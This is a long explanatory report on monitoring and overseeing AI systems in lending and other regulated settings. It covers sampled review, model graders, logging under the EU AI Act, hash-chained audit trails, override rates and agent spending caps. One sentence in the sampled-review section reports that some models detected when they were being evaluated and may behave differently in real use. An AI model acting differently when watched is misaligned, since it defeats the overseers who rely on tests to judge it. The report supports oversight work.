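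Outcomes can also change while the model's outputs stay the same. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which invited evidence on how AI medical devices perform in real use, lists user behaviour, how a device fits into clinical work and changes to clinical guidelines among the possible causes. For example, radiologists might check every scan that a tool marks as normal in its first month, but check only a few of them a year later. The tool would miss the same share of tumours as before, but radiologists would catch fewer of the ones it missed.

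Averages can hide harm to one group, so the lender should break its figures down by group. The figures for smaller groups will be less certain. Suppose that in one month the lender approves 60% of 1,000 applicants under 65 and 51% of 100 older applicants. The gap is nine percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 19, so chance alone could explain it. If the same rates continue for six months, the interval narrows to between about 5 and 13. By then the lender has strong evidence of a difference, but it has already made decisions about 600 older applicants.

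A real gap in approvals may still have a legitimate explanation, such as differences in income or existing debt. Comparing default rates among approved borrowers provides a further check. If 1% of older borrowers default and 3% of younger ones do, the lender may be holding older applicants to a stricter standard. But the older group might include more very safe borrowers, which would lower its default rate even if the standard were the same. Comparing borrowers who only just qualified is therefore more informative, though it leaves even fewer cases.

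Sometimes the organisation does not know who belongs to which group. Many firms do not collect data on ethnicity or disability, and a chatbot's operator may not know whether a user is a child or a doctor. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know more about users without collecting information that identifies them. A firm could ask a sample of users which groups they belong to, although those who answer may differ from those who refuse.

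### Sampled human review

When a system drafts letters or answers questions, people usually read a sample of its outputs and count the errors. Score bands are little use for such a system.

Suppose the limit on a bank's system is an error rate of 3%, and reviewers find 8 errors in a random sample of 400 outputs. The observed error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.0% to 3.9% (calculated by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions). Because the interval includes 3%, the bank has not shown whether the system meets the limit or breaches it.

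The bank would need no more than five errors in 400 outputs, or a 2% error rate across about 1,120 outputs, to bring the upper end of the interval below 3%. It should decide before the review whether its limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of the interval. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever the system passes.

The sample also has to come from ordinary use. If reviewers read only conversations that ended in a complaint, they will overestimate the error rate, and if they read only those that staff chose to save, they may underestimate it. Test questions are a poor substitute for real conversations. Rao and colleagues noted that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

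A random sample may contain very few of the outputs that matter most. Suppose a bank's system writes 10,000 letters a month, of which 9,000 are routine and 1,000 explain a refusal. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 refusal letters. The bank could instead review 200 letters of each type.

| Type of letter | Letters a month | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
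| Routine | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Refusal | 1,000 | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The sample contains 14 errors in 400 letters, or 3.5%, but this overstates the system's error rate because refusals make up half the sample and only 10% of all letters. Weighting each type of letter by its share of the total gives an overall rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.5%. Both the overall rate and the 6% rate for refusals belong in the monthly report, because accurate routine letters don't help an applicant who receives a wrong explanation.

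Reviewers also make mistakes. They may accept a plausible error if they see the system's answer before forming their own view. A bank can reduce this risk by having some reviewers decide the case before seeing the answer and by giving a share of the cases to two people. Both steps add to the already high cost of review. Review also requires employees to read customers' messages, which may contain medical or family details. NIST's participants asked how to review a system's records while preserving privacy, but NIST's report gives no general answer.

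### Grading by another model

People cannot read everything, so many organisations have a second AI model grade the outputs of the first. This lets them check every output instead of 400 a month. But the grader also makes errors, so the share of outputs it flags can be very different from the share that are wrong.

Two figures describe a grader's reliability. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it does not flag. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. The grader flags 180 of the faulty outputs and 490 (5%) of the 9,800 sound ones. In total it flags 670 outputs, or 6.7% of them, which is more than three times the true error rate of 2%.

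In practice the bank knows the flag rate and wants the error rate. If p is the true error rate, f the flag rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the figures above, p = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the figures for the grader, especially its specificity when errors are rare. The same flag rate implies an error rate of 0.8% if the true specificity is 94% and 3.1% if it is 96%, so one percentage point either way can decide whether the system meets a 3% limit. To know the specificity to within one point, the bank would need people to check about 1,800 sound outputs. Automated grading therefore moves much of the human work to checking the grader, and the bank has to repeat that check when a supplier updates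 the grader or customers start asking about new subjects.

Having people read only the flagged outputs does not solve the problem. In the example, they would find that about 27% of the flags were real errors, which is useful for fixing individual cases, but they would learn nothing about the 20 errors among the 9,330 unflagged outputs. If they also checked 200 of the unflagged outputs and found no errors, there could still be up to about 140 missed errors by the rule of three.

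*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tests how well small models can grade the outputs of deployed AI systems. The preprint proposes "governance from metrics", which means that a company should measure compliance continuously in live use instead of judging it at an audit. Dussert built open-source software to do this. A company chooses criteria, such as privacy or transparency, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. Grading models then score the live outputs. If a deployed model scores below the minimum on any criterion, the software stops sending it work. If the graders disagree by more than a set amount, a person decides.

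To test the graders, Dussert assembled 49 pairs of prompts and responses covering five criteria, with four yes-or-no questions about each pair. The answer key drew on sources such as decisions by the French data protection authority and security guidelines. Four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, answered the questions in three orders. The table gives the share of their answers that matched the key.

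| Grading model | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The largest of the four models, mistral:7b, did barely better than a coin toss, which would match half the answers on average. But in a separate test its explanations agreed with its own scores 93% of the time, so a manager who read them might well have found them convincing. The order of the questions mattered a great deal for the other models. On privacy, phi4-mini fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the order changed, even though it was grading the same responses.

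Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 69%. At a true error rate of 2%, it would flag about 32% of all outputs, and only one flag in 23 would be right. If both figures were 51.5%, which is close to guessing, the correction would be useless, because the formula's denominator would shrink to 0.03 and an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would become an error of 33 points in the corrected error rate.

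Dussert got a better result, 72.6%, by assigning each criterion to the model that had done best on it. That figure is probably too optimistic, because Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the models and to score the combination. Each criterion had about ten cases, and Dussert put the uncertainty at roughly 30 percentage points either way. Experts had not yet validated the answer key. The models were small, so their results are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models would grade.

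Sending disagreements to a person is sensible, but it only catches errors on which the graders differ. Dussert found that small models tended to answer "compliant" by default when asked for a simple true or false. Several graders with that tendency could all approve the same bad response, and no person would review it. The software's drift detection worked, but Dussert had not tested it on data from live use. The study therefore supports the aim of continuous measurement more than this particular method.

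### When the right answer comes late or never

Every method so far assumes that someone can eventually tell whether an output was right. But ground truth is often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", a phrase Rao and colleagues quote from the literature.

A lender does not learn whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, and those missing outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applications and 210 of those borrowers default, a rate of 3%. If it had also approved the other 3,000, the overall default rate could have been anywhere from 2.1%, if all of them had repaid, to 32.1%, if none had.

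The missing outcomes can make a worsening system look better. In the earlier example, the high-risk band grew from 20% to 30% of applicants. If the system had started placing safe borrowers in that band by mistake, the default rate among approved borrowers could stay flat or even fall, and a dashboard that tracked only defaults would not show the mistake. The harm would fall on the people it wrongly declined, who do not appear in the repayment data.

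Lenders have several partial remedies. They can buy credit bureau data on declined applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but another lender approved those people, so they were probably safer than the rest. They can also estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. This assumes that the two groups behave alike when those characteristics match, which is difficult to check and may be what is in doubt.

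The most direct remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would decline. If a lender did this for 100 people and 12 defaulted, it could estimate a default rate of 12% for the whole declined group, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%. But this costs money and can harm borrowers who take on debt they cannot repay, so the lender would have to keep the loans small and exclude people for whom the risk is plainly too high. The estimate would then not apply to the excluded people.

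Approved loans present a different difficulty, because the bank learns only later which ones default. If it counts defaults over twelve months, a fault that begins in January will not show up fully until the following January. Missed first payments provide an earlier signal, but they are useful only while they continue to predict defaults, so the bank has to recheck that relation each time the twelve-month results arrive.

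Growth can lower a lender's default rate because newer loans have had less time to default. Suppose 1% of loans default within six months and 4% within a year. A lender with 1,000 year-old loans and 1,000 six-month-old loans has had 50 defaults, or 2.5% of the total. If it had made twice as many of the newer loans, it would have had 60 defaults among 3,000 loans, or 2%, although its borrowers would be no safer. Analysts avoid this problem by comparing loans of the same age, for example the six-month default rates of loans made in March and in September.

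In other settings, acting on an output can make it hard to tell whether the output was right. When a fraud detector blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. When a hospital's system warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the patient in time, the warning may look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that judged the system by how often its warnings came true could therefore give it a lower score for warnings that helped patients. Clinicians can help by reviewing a sample of cases, as long as they look at the patient's condition at the time of the warning and not only at the outcome.

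A written reply may never have a single correct answer to be checked against. Two good financial advisers could give a customer different replies that are both acceptable. The bank then needs written criteria, such as whether a reply states the fee correctly. Scores on these criteria show how well the system meets them, but they don't measure the customer's eventual financial position, which matters more and will depend on many other things.

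### Baselines, thresholds and how often to measure

Several participants in the NIST workshops did not know what baseline to compare a system's performance with, or how large a change should prompt action. These choices can determine whether a measurement detects anything.

Suppose the high-risk band grows from 20% to 30% over ten months, one percentage point a month, while the low-risk band shrinks to match. If a lender compares each month with the month before, the PSI never exceeds 0.001, but measured against the original baseline it climbs to 0.063. Resetting the baseline every month conveniently removes old seasonal patterns and past product changes, but it can also hide a slow decline. Keeping both comparisons takes almost no extra work.

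How often to measure was another open question for NIST's participants, one of whom asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. When the number of reviews is fixed, more frequent checks are not always better, because each check covers fewer outputs. For example, a bank that reviews 400 outputs once a month would expect about 8 errors at its normal rate of 2%, and 16 if the rate doubled to 4%. If it reviewed 100 outputs a week instead, it would expect about 2 errors per check at the normal rate and 4 at the doubled rate, a difference that is harder to distinguish from chance.

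| Schedule | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of detecting the doubling within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of 400 a month | 14 errors | About 3% | About 73% |
| Four weekly samples of 100 | 6 errors in any week | About 6% | About 61% |

The weekly schedule can catch the problem three weeks sooner, but it is less likely to catch it within the month and produces twice as many false alarms. A chart that adds up the weekly results has some of the benefits of both schedules. For a fault that could hurt people badly within days, the bank would need more reviews or automatic checks, because no way of dividing 400 cases would be fast enough.

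A threshold can also change the behaviour of the people it applies to. NIST's participants mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people are under pressure to meet it. If a team's bonus depends on an error rate below 3%, its reviewers have a reason to record doubtful cases as matters of style rather than errors. Participants also raised the streetlight effect, in which people search where data is easiest to get. A bank can measure a chatbot's response times to the millisecond without knowing whether customers understood the answers. Having someone outside the team review some of the same cases would help with the first problem, but the second requires the bank to pay for data it does not yet have.

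In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA observed that companies evaluate many AI medical devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which metrics companies use in practice, how they combine expert review with automated monitoring, and what triggers a closer evaluation. It especially wanted to hear about methods already working at scale in clinics. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request was for discussion only and proposed no new rules, so a device maker could not cite it as a standard, but its questions are a fair guide to what the agency had not settled.

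Cost is a real objection to monitoring, particularly for small organisations. Rao and colleagues reported that some firms may avoid monitoring because it is too expensive, and that those without enough AI experts risk "blind spots and overconfidence". The bank guidance allows for this by tying the effort to a model's importance. A tool that suggests titles for internal documents may need little more than a way for staff to report problems, while a system that decides who gets a mortgage could justify most of the measurements described here.

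Some use is not measured at all. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was difficult not to know which systems employees use, including on personal devices. If loan officers draft refusal letters with their own chatbot accounts, a review of the bank's approved system will not include those letters. Even for approved systems, the records may be spread across several suppliers' servers, and an analyst who finds a faulty letter may be unable to tell which model version wrote it.

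## Logs and the reconstruction of decisions

When a bank uses an AI system to write letters, an analyst can trace a faulty letter to a model version only if the system recorded the version when it wrote the letter. If the bank forgot to measure last month's error rate, it can often still do so by sampling the letters it kept, but it can't go back and record what the system did at the time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

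Once the postponed duties apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs are meant to identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The Act specifies minimum contents for the logs of only one class of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, such as credit scoring, the Act has no such list and leaves the detail to a technical standard. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found no list in the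 Commission's 2025 request to the European standards bodies either, only an instruction to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", which is part of the Act itself.

Standards may still fill the gap. A European draft on logging was open for public comment until August 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page lists a final draft of the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging.

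Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, so a bank that rents its model may also need a contractual right to the supplier's records. Banks keep these logs with the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

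The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a lender that needs a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted. Mahale points out that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, which is twenty times as long. If a provider kept logs only for the minimum period, an authority investigating in year three could read how the system was supposed to work, but not what it had done more than six months earlier.

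### The fields of a useful record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions while loan officers keep authority over lending. Months after launch, a customer complains that she followed the chatbot's guidance and underwriters then found the product unsuitable for her income. In many organisations, the information needed to investigate such a complaint is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

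The table adds invented details to this case. The customer earns £34,000 a year and once received a £9,000 bonus. The prompt is the bank's standing instructions to the model, and a tool call is a request the model sends to other software.

| Field | What the investigator finds | What the bank cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The conversation took place on 3 March, two days before a change to the prompt | Which settings were live |
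| Model and prompt version | The exact model and instructions behind the reply | Whether an update caused the fault, and who else used that version |
| Input | She gave her salary as £34,000 and called the bonus a one-off | Whether she or the chatbot got her income wrong |
| Retrieved documents | The chatbot fetched a lending policy that counted bonuses as income, which the bank had replaced in January | Whether the fault began in the model or in the document store |
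| Tool calls | The chatbot sent an income of £43,000 to the affordability calculator | Whether the calculator failed or received a wrong figure |
| Output | The chatbot wrote "you qualify", not "you may qualify" | What the bank told her |
| Filter results | The filter for unsuitable advice ran and raised no alarm | Whether the filter missed the problem or was switched off |
| Reviewer and action taken | A named loan officer forwarded the recommendation unchanged | Who could have caught the error, and whether anyone tried |

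With the full record, an investigator can trace the error from the old policy to the inflated income to the wrong advice. If the retrieved documents were missing from it, the model would appear to have added the £9,000 by itself. The bank might then replace the model and leave the old policy in place. It also couldn't search for other customers whose conversations drew on the same document.

These fields cover a single conversation. Ojewale and colleagues propose using shared identifiers to link them to a record of who approved each version, for what use and with what exceptions. The bank could then check whether anyone had authorised the chatbot to recommend products.

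The reviewer field is easy to fill in badly. In the mortgage case, a name and the word "approved" would not establish that the loan officer saw the £43,000 figure or had the authority to change the recommendation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs miss handoffs between a person and an AI system and do not show who owned the final decision. Its examples include Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the legal recording duty without showing that effective human oversight was possible.

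### Reconstruction, reproduction and explanation

Reconstruction establishes what happened, as in the mortgage case. Reproduction means running the system again and getting the same output. Explanation establishes why the model produced that output rather than another. People often use "traceability" for all three, so some firms promise too much and others conclude that logging is pointless.

Reconstruction does not require a rerun. The stored reply is evidence of what the customer read, even if the model never writes it again.

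Reproducing a decision by rerunning the model is less dependable. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) disputes the common assumption that this setting, together with fixed random seeds, guarantees consistent outputs. One cause, which Mahale takes from work by Thinking Machines Lab, is that servers process requests in batches that vary with demand. The batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, which may change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the text then diverges. Suppliers also change their models without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends archiving the raw outputs, which is good advice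 for banks too.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time at temperature zero, while larger models were less consistent. It recommends the smaller models for all regulated tasks, which I think goes too far.

 

Reproducibility doesn't guarantee correctness, since a small model can give the same wrong answer every time. An auditor who has the stored output also seldom needs to regenerate it.

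Reruns are more useful as a sample of the system's behavior. The bank could ask the recorded version the customer's question 100 times, with the same documents. If 30 replies count the bonus as income, other customers have probably received the same advice. If none do, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The original reply remains on record whatever the reruns show.

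A log can suggest why a system produced an output but can't prove it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails offer traceability "but not causal explanation". In the mortgage case, the order of events suggests that the old policy was the cause, and the bank can test this by rerunning the question with the new policy to see whether the bonus disappears. If it does, the test identifies the document as a cause but doesn't show how the model processed it. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because a fluent answer may not describe the process that produced the output.

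### Whether reliable outcomes are enough

Some practitioners doubt that regulators can get the traceability they ask for. QA Financial quoted one, Jennifer J.K., as saying that language models "compress information in fundamentally non-invertible ways", which would make full reconstruction impossible. Training condenses huge amounts of text into a fixed set of numbers, and nobody can reliably work backwards from an answer to everything that shaped it. This is a serious objection to any promise of complete explanation, but a bank can still save the document its chatbot retrieved and the reply it sent.

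Some respondents to the FCA suggested that robust and consistently beneficial outcomes might provide enough assurance even when nobody can explain a model's workings step by step. This is reasonable for a fraud filter. A supervisor who can see what the filter blocked, how many customers successfully complained and how quickly staff can switch it off may not need to know why it scored one payment at 0.83 instead of 0.79.

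The argument is weaker where outcomes can't be observed, such as whether a declined borrower would have repaid, and it fails when a particular person is owed reasons. A lender whose decisions are right 97% of the time cannot use that figure to tell an applicant whether its decision about her was wrong, or what she could change before applying again.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The right applies to most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale treats this right as in force since August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duties. That date is open to the same doubt as the one for Article 72, because Article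 86 also depends on the postponed definition of high-risk systems.

The deployer owes this explanation even if a supplier built the system. On Mahale's reading, the explanation does not have to cover how the system produced its output. A loan officer who weighed a score against income and existing debts can therefore give the main elements of the decision, but one who just accepted the score can explain little beyond the number itself. A bank can avoid this problem by using a scorecard with visible weights for the decision and the language model only for the conversation.

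### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent might search a customer's records, ask a second agent to assess them and then submit an application to another company's system. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then captures the complete decision and that the evidence is spread across several agents. Mahale proposes giving every step a shared identifier, a position in the sequence and a pointer to the step whose output it used. Without these, an investigator may be unable to connect the logs, even if each one is accurate.

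Longer tasks are also less likely to be logged completely. If each step has a 99% chance of being logged and failures are independent, a 50-step task will have a complete log only about 60% of the time.

Investigators also need to know who allowed each important action. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that a security standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for logs of the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. The parameters matter because a manager who approved a £500 refund did not approve one for £5,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that reconstructing this chain of authority is a legal obligation for agents that count as high-risk, although the Act does not prescribe a technical design.

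Finding the step that caused an outcome is harder still. Mahale simulated a four-step task in which only a retrieval and a later tool call affected the result. An obvious test is to change one step, rerun everything after it and measure how far the average result moves. In the worked example, changing a step that had no effect, before the retrieval, moved the result by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as changing the retrieval did. The rerun had caused this by repeating the retrieval with a fresh random choice.

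Reusing the original random choices for the later steps reduces the useless step's effect to zero, as it should. But an analyst can do this only if the system recorded how it generated those choices, which is easy to arrange during design and impossible to add afterwards. Even then, the retrieval scored zero in about one run in ten because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. Mahale has not tested the method on a live system. Any such test would also need labels on tools that are unsafe to rerun, so that an investigation does not send a second payment.

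### Protecting logs against alteration

Ordinary application logs can capture an agent's tool calls and answers, but a regulator may ask months later for proof that nobody has changed them, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any record into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different one. Each new fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

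fingerprint of record n = H(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting that fingerprint breaks the link to record 41, and each further correction breaks the next link, through to the end of the file. Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source version that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

An administrator who controls the whole file can still edit record 40 and recalculate everything after it, or delete the latest records and leave a shorter but valid chain. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the newest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service. If it does this daily, insiders have at most a day to rewrite a record unnoticed.

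A valid chain does not prove that the records were complete or true when the system wrote them. The bank needs an independent count to check this. If its mailing contractor posted 10,000 letters and the log contains 9,940, the bank has 60 unlogged letters to investigate.

### Long retention and data protection

The customer's messages and the chatbot's replies are the most useful fields in the mortgage dispute, and the most personal. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to prefer metadata to raw text and to redact what they can. This protects customers, but it can also weaken their case, because a fingerprint of the reply can confirm that an exact copy is genuine but cannot recover the words "you qualify" if no copy survives.

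EU data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it for its purpose. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The minimum does not determine how much longer a bank may keep the logs, and it does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Mahale proposes keeping execution records as long as the technical documentation, which would be ten years, but acknowledges not having analysed the conflict with data-protection law. Keeping every mortgage conversation for ten years would be hard to justify when only a few lead to disputes.

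A bank can reduce the conflict by keeping some fields longer than others. It might keep full conversations for as long as complaints and defaults usually take to emerge, and hold the relevant records longer if a customer complains. After that, it could delete the text and keep the time, versions, tool names and outcomes. Data-protection law still covers the remaining fields if they can be linked to the customer.

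Deletion can also break a hash chain that contains the text. The bank can avoid this by storing conversations separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. Someone could still recover a short entry, such as a salary, by calculating the fingerprints of likely values until one matched. To prevent this, the bank can add a secret random value to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and destroy that value along with the text. After deletion, the bank could still establish which version served the customer, but not what she was told.

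## Human oversight and the power to stop a system

As in the mortgage case, an approver's name in a log is weak evidence of oversight. Yet many rules rely on people to catch errors that testing and monitoring miss. A firm that relies on its staff for this needs evidence that they find errors and can switch the system off when correcting individual outputs is no longer enough.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

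Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The requirement has been postponed and will not bind providers of credit-scoring systems until December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example at a lender | Evidence that they can |
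|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | An officer knows that the system handles irregular incomes badly | Officers pick out the doubtful cases in a test set |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | An officer checks the stated income before accepting a score | Officers catch errors that the bank has planted among ordinary cases |
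| Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows whether a score is a probability or a ranking | Officers explain sample scores correctly |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer approves an applicant whom the system would decline | Overrides that took effect, with the reasons |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A duty manager suspends automated refusals | A timed drill |

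The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, they must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

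The Act's wording on automation bias is fairly weak, because a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) analyses this provision and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and targets that tempt people to click "accept".

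Article 26(2) sets out the deployer's oversight duty. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it as a requirement to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. Certificates usually document competence and training, but authority is harder to document. For example, an officer might be able to accept a recommendation with one click but need a written justification and a manager's signature to reject it. The officer has the authority on paper, but the process discourages its use. A bank could look for this problem by comparing how long it takes to accept and to reject a recommendation, and by checking how often managers refuse to sign.

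Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but no guideline can establish that a particular team is good at oversight. One commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

### What an override rate can show

An override is a human decision to reject or change what the system produced. Banks can easily count overrides, but the count means little by itself. An override rate of 1% could come from an excellent system or from officers who approve nearly everything.

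Independent review of a sample of the system's recommendations can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and officers override 100 of them. Reviewers outside the team check a random sample and find that 4% of the recommendations were wrong, which implies about 400 errors. Even if every override corrected an error, the officers caught only about a quarter of the errors.

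The sample has to contain the system's original recommendations, before any officer intervened. If the reviewers had sampled final decisions and found 4% of those wrong, the 400 errors would exclude any that officers had already corrected. The ceiling would then fall to 100 out of 500, or a fifth.

The 4% error rate is also an estimate. If it came from 16 errors in a sample of 400, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%, which puts the ceiling on the share of errors the officers caught between 16% and 40%. Even at 40%, they would have missed most of the errors.

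A quarter is the best case because some overrides will be mistaken. In Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, a second physician apparently agreed with the system in about two thirds of the disputed cases. If the same were true at the bank, about 33 of the 100 overrides would have corrected an error and 67 would have replaced a sound recommendation with a bad one. The bank would then have 400 − 33 + 67 = 434 errors, more than the system made without oversight. This calculation overstates the harm where both answers are acceptable, as they often are in lending. Still, a bank that reports its override rate should also report how many overrides an independent reviewer upheld.

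### Planted errors

A bank can measure detection more directly by putting known errors into the officers' queue. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage.

Suppose a bank plants 50 wrong recommendations over three months and officers catch 35. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81% by the Wilson method. If the bank's standard is 80%, the officers haven't met it, but they haven't clearly failed it either, because the interval includes 80%. With 200 planted errors and 140 caught, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%, and the bank would know it had fallen short.

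The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many errors reach customers. If the system makes 400 errors a month and officers catch 70% of them, 120 reach customers. Given the interval from the smaller test, the number could be from about 75 to 175.

The result can depend on which errors the bank plants. Suppose half of the 50 are obvious, such as a salary with an extra zero, and half are plausible, such as a one-off bonus that the system counted as regular income. Officers might catch 24 of the first 25 and 11 of the second. The overall rate is still 70%, but the officers catch nearly all the errors that a simple software check could find and miss more than half of those that only a person could catch. The bank should take its planted errors from past complaints and reviews where it can, and report the results for each type separately.

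The frequency of errors in a test also affects the result. People look harder when they expect to find something, so a test in which 20% of cases are wrong will overstate the performance of a team that normally sees an error rate of 4%. Adding 50 errors to 5,000 ordinary cases raises the rate only from 4% to about 5%, a change officers are unlikely to notice.

The bank also has to count false alarms, because an officer who rejected everything would score 100%. Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. Software should stop every planted case before it reaches a customer, and analysts should leave those cases out of the ordinary error figures.

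Both tests are worth running on the same team. If officers catch 70% of planted errors but override no more than a quarter of real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot.

### Finding out what makes reviewers better

Researchers have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first largely with pilots in simulated cockpits. Their work is a reason to expect the problem among loan officers, but a bank can't infer from it how large the problem is in its own offices or which remedy will work there, so the bank can run a small experiment to find out.

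Suppose the lender wants to know whether deciding before seeing the system's answer, as in sampled review, would help its loan officers too. It could randomly assign half the cases to be decided first and half to be decided after seeing the recommendation, with 100 planted errors in each half. If officers catch 75 errors when they decide first and 60 when they see the recommendation first, the improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28. That is reasonable evidence that the change helps, but the size of the benefit is still very uncertain. If only five officers took part, the uncertainty is even larger, because one unusually careful officer could account for much of the difference.

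Because the remedy costs time, a bank could reserve it for refusals, where a mistake hurts the applicant most.

### When there are too many decisions to review

All of this assumes that reviewers have time to look at each case. Suppose a system handles 200,000 cases a month and the bank employs ten reviewers, each with 150 hours a month for the work. They have 27 seconds per case. To spend two minutes on each, the bank would need about 45 reviewers. A firm that claims human review of every output should be able to produce this calculation, which will sometimes show that its reviewers have too little time.

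AI agents are harder to stop in time because they act as well as recommend. According to a Mondaq summary of an FCA scan of future risks, agents can carry out thousands of transactions or decisions in seconds, so harm can outpace a firm's usual oversight. If a faulty agent makes ten payments a second, averaging £50 each, and a person needs five minutes to notice and stop it, the agent will have made 3,000 payments worth £150,000.

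Firms therefore have to stop relying on a person to judge every case. Staff can review a sample of cases afterwards, which reveals patterns of error but comes too late to help the customers in the sample. Firms can also write escalation rules that send certain cases to a person before the system acts, such as payments over £1,000 or to a new payee. The reviewers then have fewer cases and more time for each. But the rules reflect what their writers thought was risky, so firms still need to sample the cases that no rule caught.

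Limits on spending and actions work without anyone watching. If the agent in the example normally spends £5,000 an hour, the bank could cap it at £20,000. The faulty agent would hit the cap after 40 seconds and lose £20,000 instead of £150,000. The bank needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, since each £50 payment would look harmless alone. It should also enforce the cap in the payment software rather than in the agent's prompt, because a malfunctioning agent may not follow its instructions.

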